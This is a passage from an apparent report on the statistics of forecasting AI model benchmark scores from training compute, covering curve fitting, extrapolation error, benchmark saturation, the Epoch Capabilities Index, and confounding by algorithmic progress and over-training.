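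These gaps can distort a fit because they aren't random. The models with known compute are mostly open-weight models and older closed ones. If o1 scored far above other models with similar compute, leaving it out would make the relation between compute and scores look tighter than it is. Costa also found seven systems, all closed, that had both a compute estimate and a result from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete half the time. Costa warns that a smooth line through these seven can't show whether compute, better methods or something else caused the improvement.

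### How the error grows with distance

Suppose a forecaster has ten models with reliable compute figures, evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. The typical error in predicting the score of one new model from a straight line is, as before,

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)² / S).

Here n is 10, the average m is 24 and the sum of squared distances S is 4.07, while x is 26 for a new model at 10^26 FLOP and s is the models' typical distance from the line. The table gives the error as a multiple of s, and then in points if s is 8:

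| New model's compute (FLOP) | Typical error | Error if s = 8 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.05 s | 8.4 points | ±16 points |
| 10^25 | 1.16 s | 9.3 points | ±17 points |
| 10^26 | 1.44 s | 11.5 points | ±21 points |
| 10^27 | 1.82 s | 14.6 points | ±27 points |

The intervals are wide even in the middle of the range. With only ten models, the forecaster has to estimate the typical error, s, from the same few points, so the interval extends 1.86 typical errors each way instead of the usual 1.64. At 10^27 FLOP, the interval covers 54 points, more than half the scale of most benchmarks.

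If the true relation bends somewhere above 10^25, the real score can fall outside the interval, and the formula gives no indication of this.

### Three curves through the same points

Suppose three models, trained with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, score 27, 50 and 73 per cent on a test. A straight line passes through all three points, and so does a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 100. But if each question has four options, guessing scores about 25, so a forecaster might reasonably start the sigmoid there. That curve also passes through all three points, but only if it levels off at 75.

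| Training compute (FLOP) | Straight line | Sigmoid from 0 | Sigmoid from 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 10^24 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10^25 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| 10^26 | 96 | 88 | 75 |
| 10^27 | 119 | 95 | 75 |

The three curves stay within about 5 points of each other inside the fitted range, but they are 21 points apart one order of magnitude above it. At 10^27, the line predicts an impossible score, one sigmoid predicts a 7-point gain from the next tenfold increase in compute, and the other predicts no gain.

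Zhang and colleagues compared curves on real data and also found that they agreed within the range of the data. Besides the sigmoid and a flat line, they tried a step function, with one level for each band of compute, and a spline, a curve that can bend in several places. On models from the next period, the average coverage error was 2.2 points for the sigmoid, 2.4 for the spline and 2.8 for the step function. These differences are small, but the researchers tested only where old and new models overlapped in compute. Above the highest band, the step function would predict the same score for any amount of compute, so the three curves' predictions would soon diverge.

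### The floor under a loss curve

Loss varies more smoothly than benchmark scores, but forecasts of loss also depend on a constant that the data barely determine. This constant is the floor in the usual formula, like E0 in the Pythia formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, warns that an error in the floor distorts the fitted exponent, which sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks.

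An invented example shows how sensitive the fitted curve is to a single measurement. Three models trained with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.29. The formula E + A / C^α fits them exactly with a floor, E, of 1.22. If the last loss is 2.31 instead, a change of less than 1 per cent, the fitted floor rises to 1.55. The two curves then predict losses of 1.72 and 1.84 at 10^25 FLOP, and the second requires about 13 times as much compute as the first to reach a loss of 1.78.

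Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in four published ladders of models, including the one for Llama 3. They used the common formula with five constants, which treats parameters and training tokens separately. Researchers usually fit it by starting a computer search from many initial guesses and keeping the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other sets of constants that fitted each ladder at least as well as that result, then extended those curves to 300 times the ladder's largest run. Depending on the ladder, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

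Some of that spread arises because the standard search missed the best possible fit by between 2 and 180 per cent. But better searching doesn't remove it. On synthetic data, two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. Such large factors can come from small disagreements about loss, because even a huge increase in compute barely lowers loss where the curve is nearly flat. The spread still matters to a company deciding how many chips to buy, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know roughly how good the model will be.

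### All models, or only the best

A forecaster who wants to know what is attainable may fit a curve to only the models that set records, as Pimpale and colleagues did for their frontier figures. This removes models with poor training recipes, but when there are few models at the top, it leaves few data points to fit.

Suppose the average score rises in a straight line with compute, and individual models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 8 points. If developers have trained fifty models at 10^24 FLOP, the best should be about 18 points above the average. If they have trained only three at 10^26, the best should be about 7 points above it. A curve through the best models would therefore rise about 11 points less than the average between the two levels. A forecaster might conclude that returns to compute were falling, when the difference came only from having fewer models at 10^26.

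Keeping only efficient models is a milder version of the same choice. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, it used only models that scored at least as well for their compute as the Llama 3 family. It expected closed models such as GPT-4o to be more efficient than Llama 3, so including older models would have made its compute estimates for the closed models too high. A similar filter is probably sensible for forecasting the next frontier model, but it leaves fewer points to fit.

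### Weighting, and the pull of one model

Fitting methods differ in how much weight they give each model. If the method minimizes squared errors in percentage points, one model that is 20 points off the curve counts as much as four that are 10 points off. If it uses the logarithm of the score, predicting 2 per cent for a model that scored 1 per cent is as large an error as predicting 80 per cent for one that scored 40 per cent. Weak models then dominate the fit, although forecasters care least about them.

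A model far from the others in compute strongly affects the result under any of these methods. Of the nine high-precision figures on Epoch AI's list, eight lie between 1.0 × 10^25 and 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10^26. If a straight line were fitted to those nine by least squares, raising Grok-3's score by 10 points would raise the line at its position by 7.9 points and steepen the slope by 5.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. That change is about half the slope of Denain's GPQA Diamond trend. An unusually large model with a disappointing score, as GPT-4.5 seemed to some observers to be, would flatten the line.

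This pull also hides the problem, because the line ends up close to the extreme model whether or not that model follows the trend. A forecaster can check by fitting the line again without that model. If the slope changes a lot, the forecast depends mostly on one company's training run.

### How researchers fit in practice

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws to see how carefully researchers handle such choices. Only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, and 19 provide their analysis code. Most do not report any meaningful check of the fitted law. Those that do mostly test whether it holds for models a few orders of magnitude larger. Only 13 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters, and the survey found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can safely cover.

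The choices can change practical advice. The best-known scaling paper from 2020 concluded that a model ten times larger needs about 5.5 times as much training data, but its 2022 successor put the figure at about ten times. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as how the learning rate changed during training and which parameters counted towards a model's size.

Li and colleagues also trained their own models, with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the same kind of law to different subsets of them. When they left out the models above roughly 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted substantially. They could correct the forecast with the larger models, but someone forecasting the next frontier model has only smaller models to fit.

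*ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares forecasting methods. Each method uses language models trained with up to 10^19 FLOP to predict the loss at 20 times that compute, and the benchmark includes a similar test for models that match images with text. No combination of curve and strategy for choosing which models to train did best on both tests, so the benchmark doesn't support using one curve everywhere. With one strategy, a simple power law gave more accurate forecasts for language models, but a formula with a floor was clearly better for the image-text models. The benchmark covers only tiny models, and its results partly depend on statistical modelling because it uses a fitted predictor to fill in the results of runs that nobody carried out.

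### Choosing which models to test

Forecasters can't train frontier models, but they can choose which existing models to evaluate. The error of a straight-line forecast shrinks as S grows, so it helps to choose models with widely different training compute. If five of the ten models in the earlier example were at 10^23 FLOP and five at 10^25, the error at 10^26 would fall from 1.44 s to 1.22 s, and at 10^27 from 1.82 s to 1.41 s. But with no models in between, the forecaster could no longer see whether the trend bends.

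Zhang and colleagues designed a method that balances these aims for their sigmoid boundary. It assumes the cost of testing a model is proportional to its number of parameters, and it repeatedly picks the model that adds most to the fit relative to that cost. A model adds more if it reduces the boundary's average uncertainty across all bands of compute, or if it comes from a band with few models so far. The method needs only each model's compute and size and a rough first estimate of the curve. With about 20 per cent of the full evaluation budget, it recovered nearly the same boundaries as the complete data, and on GPQA and MuSR 5 per cent was enough.

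This is useful for anyone updating a forecast, since testing thousands of models is expensive. It also suggests that most of those models added little information, which makes sense when so many are versions of the same few base models. However, the method saves money only on evaluation. It selects from existing models and assumes that the boundary is a sigmoid, so it can't show what happens above the largest model.

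### What helps, and what doesn't

Holding out the largest models is the most direct check, and forecasters should do it whenever they have enough data. But a curve that passes can still forecast badly at higher compute. In the example with scores of 27, 50 and 73, suppose a forecaster holds out the largest model and fits only the first two. The straight line and the sigmoid from 0 both predict exactly 73 for the held-out model, yet they disagree by 8 points at 10^26 FLOP. A successful test on one step up in compute is good evidence about that step but weaker evidence about the next.

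Fitting several plausible curves and reporting the spread is more honest than choosing one. For the three-model example, the forecast at 10^26 would be 75 to 96, plus the usual scatter. Mlodozeniec and Frei do this for loss, with an algorithm that finds the full range of forecasts from all nearly optimal fits. However, the guarantee holds only for the formula being fitted, so a different formula could give a forecast outside the range. The same is true of the intervals in the earlier table. Forecasters can widen those intervals by combining several curves, then use backtests to check whether they are wide enough, at least over extrapolation distances that past models have covered.

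Adding more mid-sized models would reduce only some of the uncertainty. If individual scores scatter by 8 points, a hundred models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP would probably be enough to distinguish the straight line from the sigmoid that starts at 25, because their shapes differ noticeably in that range. Distinguishing the line from the sigmoid that starts at 0 would take thousands of models in the same range, where the two differ by less than a point, but only one or two models at 10^27 FLOP.

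Some of the missing points could be added without training any new models. Five language models on Epoch AI's list, including o1 and o3, have public benchmark scores but no compute figure. If their developers published those figures, the list would have fourteen reliable points above 10^25 FLOP instead of nine. A curve through all fourteen might well fit worse, because o1 and o3 are reasoning models, but forecasters would learn how much worse.

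## Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

Even if every developer published its compute figures, a forecaster would still need benchmarks that distinguish the best models from one another. A benchmark stops doing this once it saturates, meaning that the leading models all score near its maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so one that separates today's leading models may be of little use for a two-year forecast.

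### Equal gains in ability, shrinking gains in score

Suppose a model's ability, measured on some scale of its own, rises by exactly one unit with every tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose also that its score follows a logistic curve, the simplest kind of sigmoid:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability)).

The last column of the table shows the same models on a version of the test in which a tenth of the questions are faulty, so nobody can get them right.

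| Training compute (FLOP) | Ability | Score | Score with a tenth of the questions faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 10^24 | 1 | 73% | 66% |
| 10^25 | 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 10^26 | 3 | 95% | 86% |
| 10^27 | 4 | 98% | 88% |

The step from ability 0 to 1 adds 23 points to the score, the step from 2 to 3 adds 7, and the step after that adds 3. Compute has the same effect on ability at each step. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the scores will get a flatter slope as they add larger models, and may conclude that returns to compute are shrinking. That could be true, but the scores on one saturated benchmark would look much the same either way.

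Estimating ability from a score also gets harder near the ceiling. On a test with 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond, chance typically moves a score of 50 per cent by 3.6 points and a score of 95 per cent by only 1.5. But the smaller error corresponds to a larger range of abilities. In this example, a forecaster's estimate of the model's compute is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 at 50 per cent, 2.1 at 95 per cent and 5 at 99 per cent.

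*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the same calculation with curves fitted to real scores. In its toy model, a score of 50 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, determines an AI model's position on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95 per cent determines it only to within 4. The essay warns against trusting the exact curves, but any S-shaped curve would give a similar pattern.

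### Faulty questions

Fitting a logistic curve to correct for a benchmark's ceiling still produces a false slowdown if the ceiling is in the wrong place. Wrong answer keys put the ceiling below 100 per cent. If a forecaster assumes it is 100 per cent and converts the scores in the last column of the table back into abilities, the estimates are −0.2, 0.7, 1.3, 1.8 and 2.0. The steps between them shrink from 0.9 to 0.2, although the true steps are all equal.

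Epoch AI found errors in 43 per cent of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, and in 40 per cent of those in Tier 4. It now rescales scores on that version so that the best possible result counts as 100 per cent, which turns a raw score of 40 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 into about 70. It also rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that the score expected from random guessing counts as zero.

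The correction works only if the error rate is right. A model with a raw score of 88 per cent has an ability of 2.0 on the scale above if the true maximum is 100 per cent, 2.5 if it is 95 and 3.8 if it is 90. A forecaster who used OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified to set the ceiling at 84 per cent could not have converted Claude Opus 5's later score of 97 per cent into an ability, because the score is above that ceiling.

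Many benchmarks have had no such audit. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round of reviews in which Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four.

### How close the leading models are

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond for 34 models released up to March 2026. The top five on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other, which is six or seven issues out of 500. Their GPQA Diamond scores spanned 9.1 points, or about 18 questions. Five equally good models could easily differ by 1.3 points by chance, so SWE-bench Verified couldn't rank the top five.

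This is weaker evidence of saturation than it looks. Amin picked the five models by their SWE-bench scores, which guarantees that those scores are close together but not that the GPQA Diamond scores are. The highest SWE-bench score in the data was also only about 81 per cent, and later models scored well above that, so the leaders had bunched up some way below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 91.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond, so the test that seemed to separate the models better was the one closer to its maximum.

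By September 2026 SWE-bench Verified was much closer to saturation. In the Vals AI runs, Claude Opus 5 scored 97 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 95. On a logistic curve, that 2-point gap represents the same difference in ability as a gap between 50 and 63 per cent. But if 5 to 10 per cent of the issues contain errors, as Epoch AI estimates, part of the difference may only reflect how well each model handles broken tests.

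The problem extends beyond coding. According to Amin, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) documents it in half of all active benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90 per cent of runs at base difficulty. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

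### Ceilings that small models can reach

Saturation matters most for a compute forecast when models trained with little compute can also reach the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues estimated how the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed depends on model size and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, this score rose between the start and end of their data from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5 and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

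At the end of the period, the estimated effect of model size is larger for MATH Level 5 than for MMLU-Pro, 0.76 against 0.47 on the scale of the logistic curve. If the formula uses natural logarithms, a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 99 per cent on MATH Level 5, a gain of 5 points, and about 76 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a gain of 24 points. The gain on MATH Level 5 is smaller because scores are already close to the maximum, so a forecaster might wrongly infer that size no longer matters for mathematics.

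These estimates concern parameters rather than compute, and a small model can use a lot of compute if trained on enough text. Still, they explain why training compute can separate models well on MMLU-Pro but hardly at all on MATH Level 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scores on knowledge-heavy tests still depend on model size, and that post-training doesn't remove the advantage of larger base models on those tests.

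Some of the high mathematics scores could also reflect memorised problems. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by comparing 90 models' results on 500 MATH problems with their results on the 2025 AIME. Only models released after that competition could have been trained on its questions. These models did slightly better on AIME than their MATH results predicted, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.15). The comparison provides little evidence about whether models memorised MATH problems, which were public before any of the models came out.

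### Putting many tests on one scale

The main remedy is to combine easy and hard benchmarks into a capability index. The method comes from educational testing, where it is known as item response theory. The Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) explains that the basic version assumes a student's chance of answering a question correctly rises with ability, and estimates one number for each question, its difficulty. The two-parameter version adds a second number, discrimination:

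chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − d))).

Here θ is the student's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. With a discrimination of 1, the chance rises from 10 to 90 per cent over 4.4 units of ability. With a discrimination of 2, this takes only 2.2 units, so the question distinguishes sharply between students within a narrow range but gives almost no information about those outside it. For AI models, a whole benchmark replaces the question, and the score replaces the chance of a correct answer.

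The formula lets a statistician compare models that have never been run on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50 per cent on an old benchmark and model B scores 88. On a new, harder benchmark, B scores 50 per cent and model C scores 73. If both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0, then A has an ability of 0 and B has an ability of 2. Because B scores 50 per cent on the new benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is also 2, and C's 73 per cent gives C an ability of 3. The statistician can then estimate, without running C on the old benchmark, that it would probably score 95 per cent there.

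The position of every model above A on this scale depends on model B. If B's old score had been 90 per cent, B, C and every later model that took the new benchmark would move up by 0.2. If B had scored 95 per cent, a 2-point error would have moved them all by 0.5. Models that link two benchmarks tend to score near the top of the old test and badly on the new one, and each test gives the least information at those extremes. Using many linking models and many overlapping tests reduces the problem because their errors partly cancel.

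### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index applies this method to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, each with at least four scores. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI estimates both at once. When a developer offers several settings for a model, such as different amounts of thinking, Epoch AI uses the model's best score on each benchmark.

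The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, so a forecaster can extend its trend line to a future model without predicting an impossible score.

Summarizing several benchmarks in a single number makes sense only if they rank models in largely the same order. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. These correlations are high partly because the models span a wide range, and almost any test ranks a 2025 model above one from 2019. Correlations are probably lower among models of similar age, which forecasters find hardest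 to tell apart.

The index also doesn't correct for differences in training methods. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Qwen2.5-72B scores 129.1 and Llama 3.1-405B scores 129.0, though the Llama model took nearly five times as much compute. Llama 3-70B, which took about as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B, scores 122.6. The gap between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B is 6.5 points on the index, compared with 36 points on MATH Level 5.

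### Values that change

Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together, so a new benchmark result can change a model's score without a retest. An early table gave GPT-5 nano a score of 138.8 at its high setting, and by September 2026 the model's score was 141.1. Some of that increase may come from combining settings, which Epoch AI did not do in the early table. But statisticians expect some movement anyway. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* notes that estimates from two samples differ even after rescaling.

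A change of 2 points is small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but large compared with the differences among leading models at any one time, which a forecast for the next release has to predict. Today's index values for old models already contain information from newer models and newer benchmarks, so a fair backtest would use the index as it stood on the date of the forecast.

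### Who chooses the benchmarks

The index covers only the abilities its benchmarks test. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. These criteria are sensible, but they favour whatever developers and their customers care about at the time. Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks are older tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA, with scores that developers reported themselves. Many of the newer ones test coding or work with computer tools, which the leading companies have prioritised.

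The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks are largely a product of the models. People write new tests of things current models can almost do, and companies then train for them. If the index follows those priorities, it may rise faster than ability in areas companies are not targeting, and a curve of index against compute would attribute the difference to compute. A forecaster could check for this by recalculating each model's index value using only benchmarks that existed before its release.

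Training models to do well on specific benchmarks is a related problem. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others, which would make those models look better than they are. Open-weight models also have the best compute figures, so they dominate most compute fits. A curve fitted to them could overestimate what a closed model would score with the same compute, all else equal.

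### Whether a point means the same everywhere

A 10-point gain on the index is equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150 only under the assumption of a logistic curve. Benchmark scores show fairly directly which models are better, but the distances between models depend on the curve the statistician assumed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

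The curve used to convert benchmark scores into a capability index can affect whether returns to compute appear to change near the frontier. Suppose three models trained with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP have index values of 130, 140 and 150, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly might fit the benchmark scores about as well but put the third model at 155. The models would keep the same order, but returns to compute would appear to be growing. Anyone who reports that the relation between compute and the index bends near the frontier should show that the bend remains under a different choice of curve.

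Outside measures offer a partial check. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of task length. If that still held at 160, it would suggest that points there are worth about as much as before. But the check is not independent, because the time horizon is one of the index's 59 benchmarks. It also gets harder to make as METR runs short of tasks difficult enough for the best models.

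### Where the measurement is most precise

Epoch AI publishes a 90 per cent range for almost every model. In its data of September 2026, the typical width of that range depends strongly on the model's value:

| ECI value | Median width of the range |
|---|---|
| Below 110 | 19 points |
| 110 to 130 | 9.7 |
| 130 to 145 | 5.1 |
| 145 to 155 | 3.7 |
| 155 to 160 | 4.4 |
| Above 160 | 5.9 |

The uncertainty range for Meta's LLaMA-7B, for example, is 85.6 to 103.4, while GPT-5.1's is only 148.6 to 150.8. Over most of the scale, the evidence therefore supports the rival view that models become easier to measure precisely as they improve. A compute curve fitted to small models from 2023 relies on scores that are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so some of the scatter among those models is probably measurement error.

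Part of the pattern comes from how Epoch AI works. It focuses on testing models that could be at the frontier, so older and smaller models have fewer scores, many of them from developers' own reports. It also fixes GPT-5 at 150, which makes models close to GPT-5 look more certain. Fixing a model's value can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and models near it, such as xAI's Grok-2, still have ranges of about 6 points.

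The ranges widen again at the top, as expected if the best models score near the maximum on most of the tests. Only four models in the data have values above 160, so the figure of 5.9 is rough. Those four, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are within 1.5 points of each other. Each one's range includes the other three values, so the index couldn't rank them even with 59 benchmarks. But their ranges are only about a third as wide as those of the weakest models, so saturation had not made the leading models harder to measure than the small ones.

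Epoch AI calculated these ranges by bootstrapping, which meant repeating the estimate on 500 resampled versions of the data and recording how much each model's value moved. On 4 November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian model, which starts with an assumption about which values are plausible, then uses the scores to work out a probability for every possible value. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and makes it possible to compare AI models directly. For example, it can estimate how likely it is that one model is more capable than another, even if their ranges overlap.

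The switch also makes it harder to compare earlier values with later ones. In October, Gemini 4 Argon had a value of 166. A week after the switch, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. Some of the 8-point difference could come from the new method, so a forecaster would need both models' values from the same version to know how far apart the models are.

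A Bayesian version of the index also depends on modelling choices. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild the index with several separate abilities, including agentic skill and abstract reasoning. Four of its ten runs converged on a second solution, which moved some forecast dates by months or years.

Perfect scores cause a more specific problem because, on a logistic curve, a score of 100 per cent implies infinite ability, so the statistician has to replace it with a slightly lower one. Using 99 per cent gives an ability of 4.6 on the scale used earlier, and using 99.9 per cent gives 6.9. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that Epoch AI's new statistical model is sensitive to this choice. The choice should affect strong AI models most, because they get the perfect scores. A harder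 benchmark on which they still make mistakes would reduce the problem more than any better rounding rule.

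## Algorithmic progress as a confounder

A capability index puts old and new models on one scale, but it can't show why the newer ones score higher. The largest models have usually also been the newest, so they had better architectures, cleaner data and better training methods as well as more compute. Researchers call the gain from these improvements algorithmic progress, although much of it probably comes from data. It is a confounder because it has grown alongside compute and also raises scores. A forecaster who fits scores to compute alone will attribute its effect to compute.

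### What the slope contains

Suppose a model's score depends on both its training compute, C, and its release date in years, t:

score = a + b × log10(C) + c × t.

Here b is the number of points that tenfold more compute adds if methods stay the same, and c is the number of points that a year of better methods adds at the same compute. A forecaster who leaves out the date and fits scores to log10(C) alone gets a slope of

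b + c × δ,

where δ is how many years later, on average, a model appears for each tenfold increase in compute. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias.

In an invented example, b is 5 points, c is 5 points a year, and the compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year. A tenfold increase then takes 1 / log10(5) = 1.43 years, so the fitted slope is 5 + 5 × 1.43, or about 12 points. That happens to match Denain's slope for GPQA Diamond, but in this example only 5 of those points come from compute. The table compares forecasts from this slope with the scores four hypothetical new models would get.

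| New model, compared with the latest fitted one | Forecast change | Actual change | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the compute, one year later | +8.5 | +8.5 | 0 |
| 10 times the compute, same day | +12 | +5 | 7 too high |
| Same compute, one year later | 0 | +5 | 5 too low |
| A tenth of the compute, one year later | −12 | 0 | 12 too low |

The fit works well while compute and methods advance together at their old rates, but fails when one advances without the other. The largest error in the table is for a smaller, newer model. So algorithmic progress doesn't by itself make frontier models harder to predict than mid-sized ones, and a line fitted to past frontier models may predict the next one best.

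That advantage lasts only while compute keeps growing at the old pace. If compute only doubled in a year, the same line would predict a gain of 3.7 points when the true gain would be 6.5. In the Epoch AI newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

The bias also depends on which models the forecaster includes. If releases are spread evenly over three years and models released at the same time typically differ tenfold in compute, δ falls to about 0.4 and the slope to about 7. A forecaster who includes models of all sizes could therefore get a slope of 7, while one who includes only the largest could get 12 from the same underlying relation.

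There is some sign of this bias in real data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the ECI, measures how capability rises with compute on a scale where the frontier gained 0.55 units a year. Across all models with a compute estimate, ten times as much compute went with a gain of 0.51 units. Within three Llama families, where the recipe hardly changes, the average gain for the same increase was 0.39 units. But the gains ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 across the three families, with about four models in each, so the difference could be chance.

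### Adding the release date

The obvious way to control for algorithmic progress is to add the date to the regression. Ho and colleagues did this and found that better methods added 0.37 units a year. Their figures imply that tenfold more compute added only about 0.28 units, a little over half the slope estimated without the date.

Training compute has increased over time, so the data provide little evidence for separating the effect of compute from the effect of date. If their correlation is 0.9, the uncertainty in b is 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and use the result mainly as a check on their other methods.

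Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a problem that more data wouldn't solve. A regression on date assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Suppose two developers release models on the same day, one with better methods, worth 10 points, and the other with ten times as much compute, worth 5. The first model scores 5 points higher. Because the dates are the same, the regression can only attribute this difference to compute. The estimated effect of tenfold more compute is then to lower the score by 5 points, when it really raises it by 5.

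The bias can go either way. Companies with the best methods may also have the most data, or they may feel less need to scale up because they are already ahead. Whitfill simulated a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. When better methods went with more data, at a correlation of 0.5, the regression gave 16.5 per cent. When they went with less data, it gave 93 per cent. These figures depend on how much variation between developers Whitfill assumed. Removing the bias would take either an outside event that changes a developer's compute but not its methods, or an experiment that assigns compute or methods at random, which nobody is likely to run with frontier models.

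Compute may also add little to a forecast that already uses release date. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) extracts a general factor from many benchmarks and finds that release date accounts for about half of its variation. Among the 58 models with known compute, adjusting scores for date cut the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute cut it by only 9.3. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, but it agrees with the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, in which date predicted better than compute on two of three paths for frontier models.

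### Comparing models of the same age

Another remedy is to fit only models released within a few months of each other, so that the date hardly varies. This works if those models differ in size for reasons other than date, as they often do, because developers tend to release small and large versions of a model together.

However, the small version may have been distilled from the large one, meaning that the developer trained it on the larger model's outputs. According to Ho's newsletter, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the BERT language model with 3 per cent of its training compute. The small model's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the large one, so the small model scores higher than its figure would suggest, and the slope within the window comes out too flat. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excludes distilled models for this reason, but companies don't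 always disclose which of their models are distilled. The researchers think that even OpenAI's o3 may have partly learned from GPT-4.5.

A short window also leaves very few large models, and it estimates only b, the value of more compute on a given day. Forecasting next year's model also requires c.

### Correcting for over-training

Forecasters can also correct for how developers split compute between parameters and training tokens. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla used the same compute as its earlier Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the training data. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, over 7 points more than Gopher. The split the paper recommends is about 20 tokens per parameter.

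Developers now often over-train small models, using far more tokens than is compute-optimal. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Llama 2-7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Gemma 2-9B, trained on 8 trillion (about 890 per parameter). Llama 3.1-405B was trained on only about 39 tokens per parameter. If small models waste more of their compute than large ones, a fit of capability against raw compute exaggerates the slope.

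Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, give a formula for the loss of an over-trained model:

loss = E + (p × M^η + q × M^(−η)) × C^(−η).

M is the number of tokens per parameter, E is the loss that remains with unlimited compute, and p, q and η are fitted constants. The term in brackets is smallest at the compute-optimal M and grows as M moves away from it. A forecaster can correct a model's compute by replacing it with the compute that would reach the same loss at the compute-optimal M, as Pimpale and colleagues did with a similar formula.

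If η is 0.185, which is about what controlled experiments on loss suggest, and the best M is 20, then Llama 2-7B's 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP are equivalent to about 4.5 × 10^22, and Gemma 2-9B's 4.3 × 10^23 to about 1.3 × 10^23. If scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, these corrections lower the two models' expected scores by about 3 and 6 points, respectively.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to small runs and accurately predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the compute-optimal number. That run took 300 times as much compute as the runs in the fit. They also predicted a compute-optimal model's average error over 17 benchmark tasks to within one percentage point, from runs that used one-twentieth of its compute.

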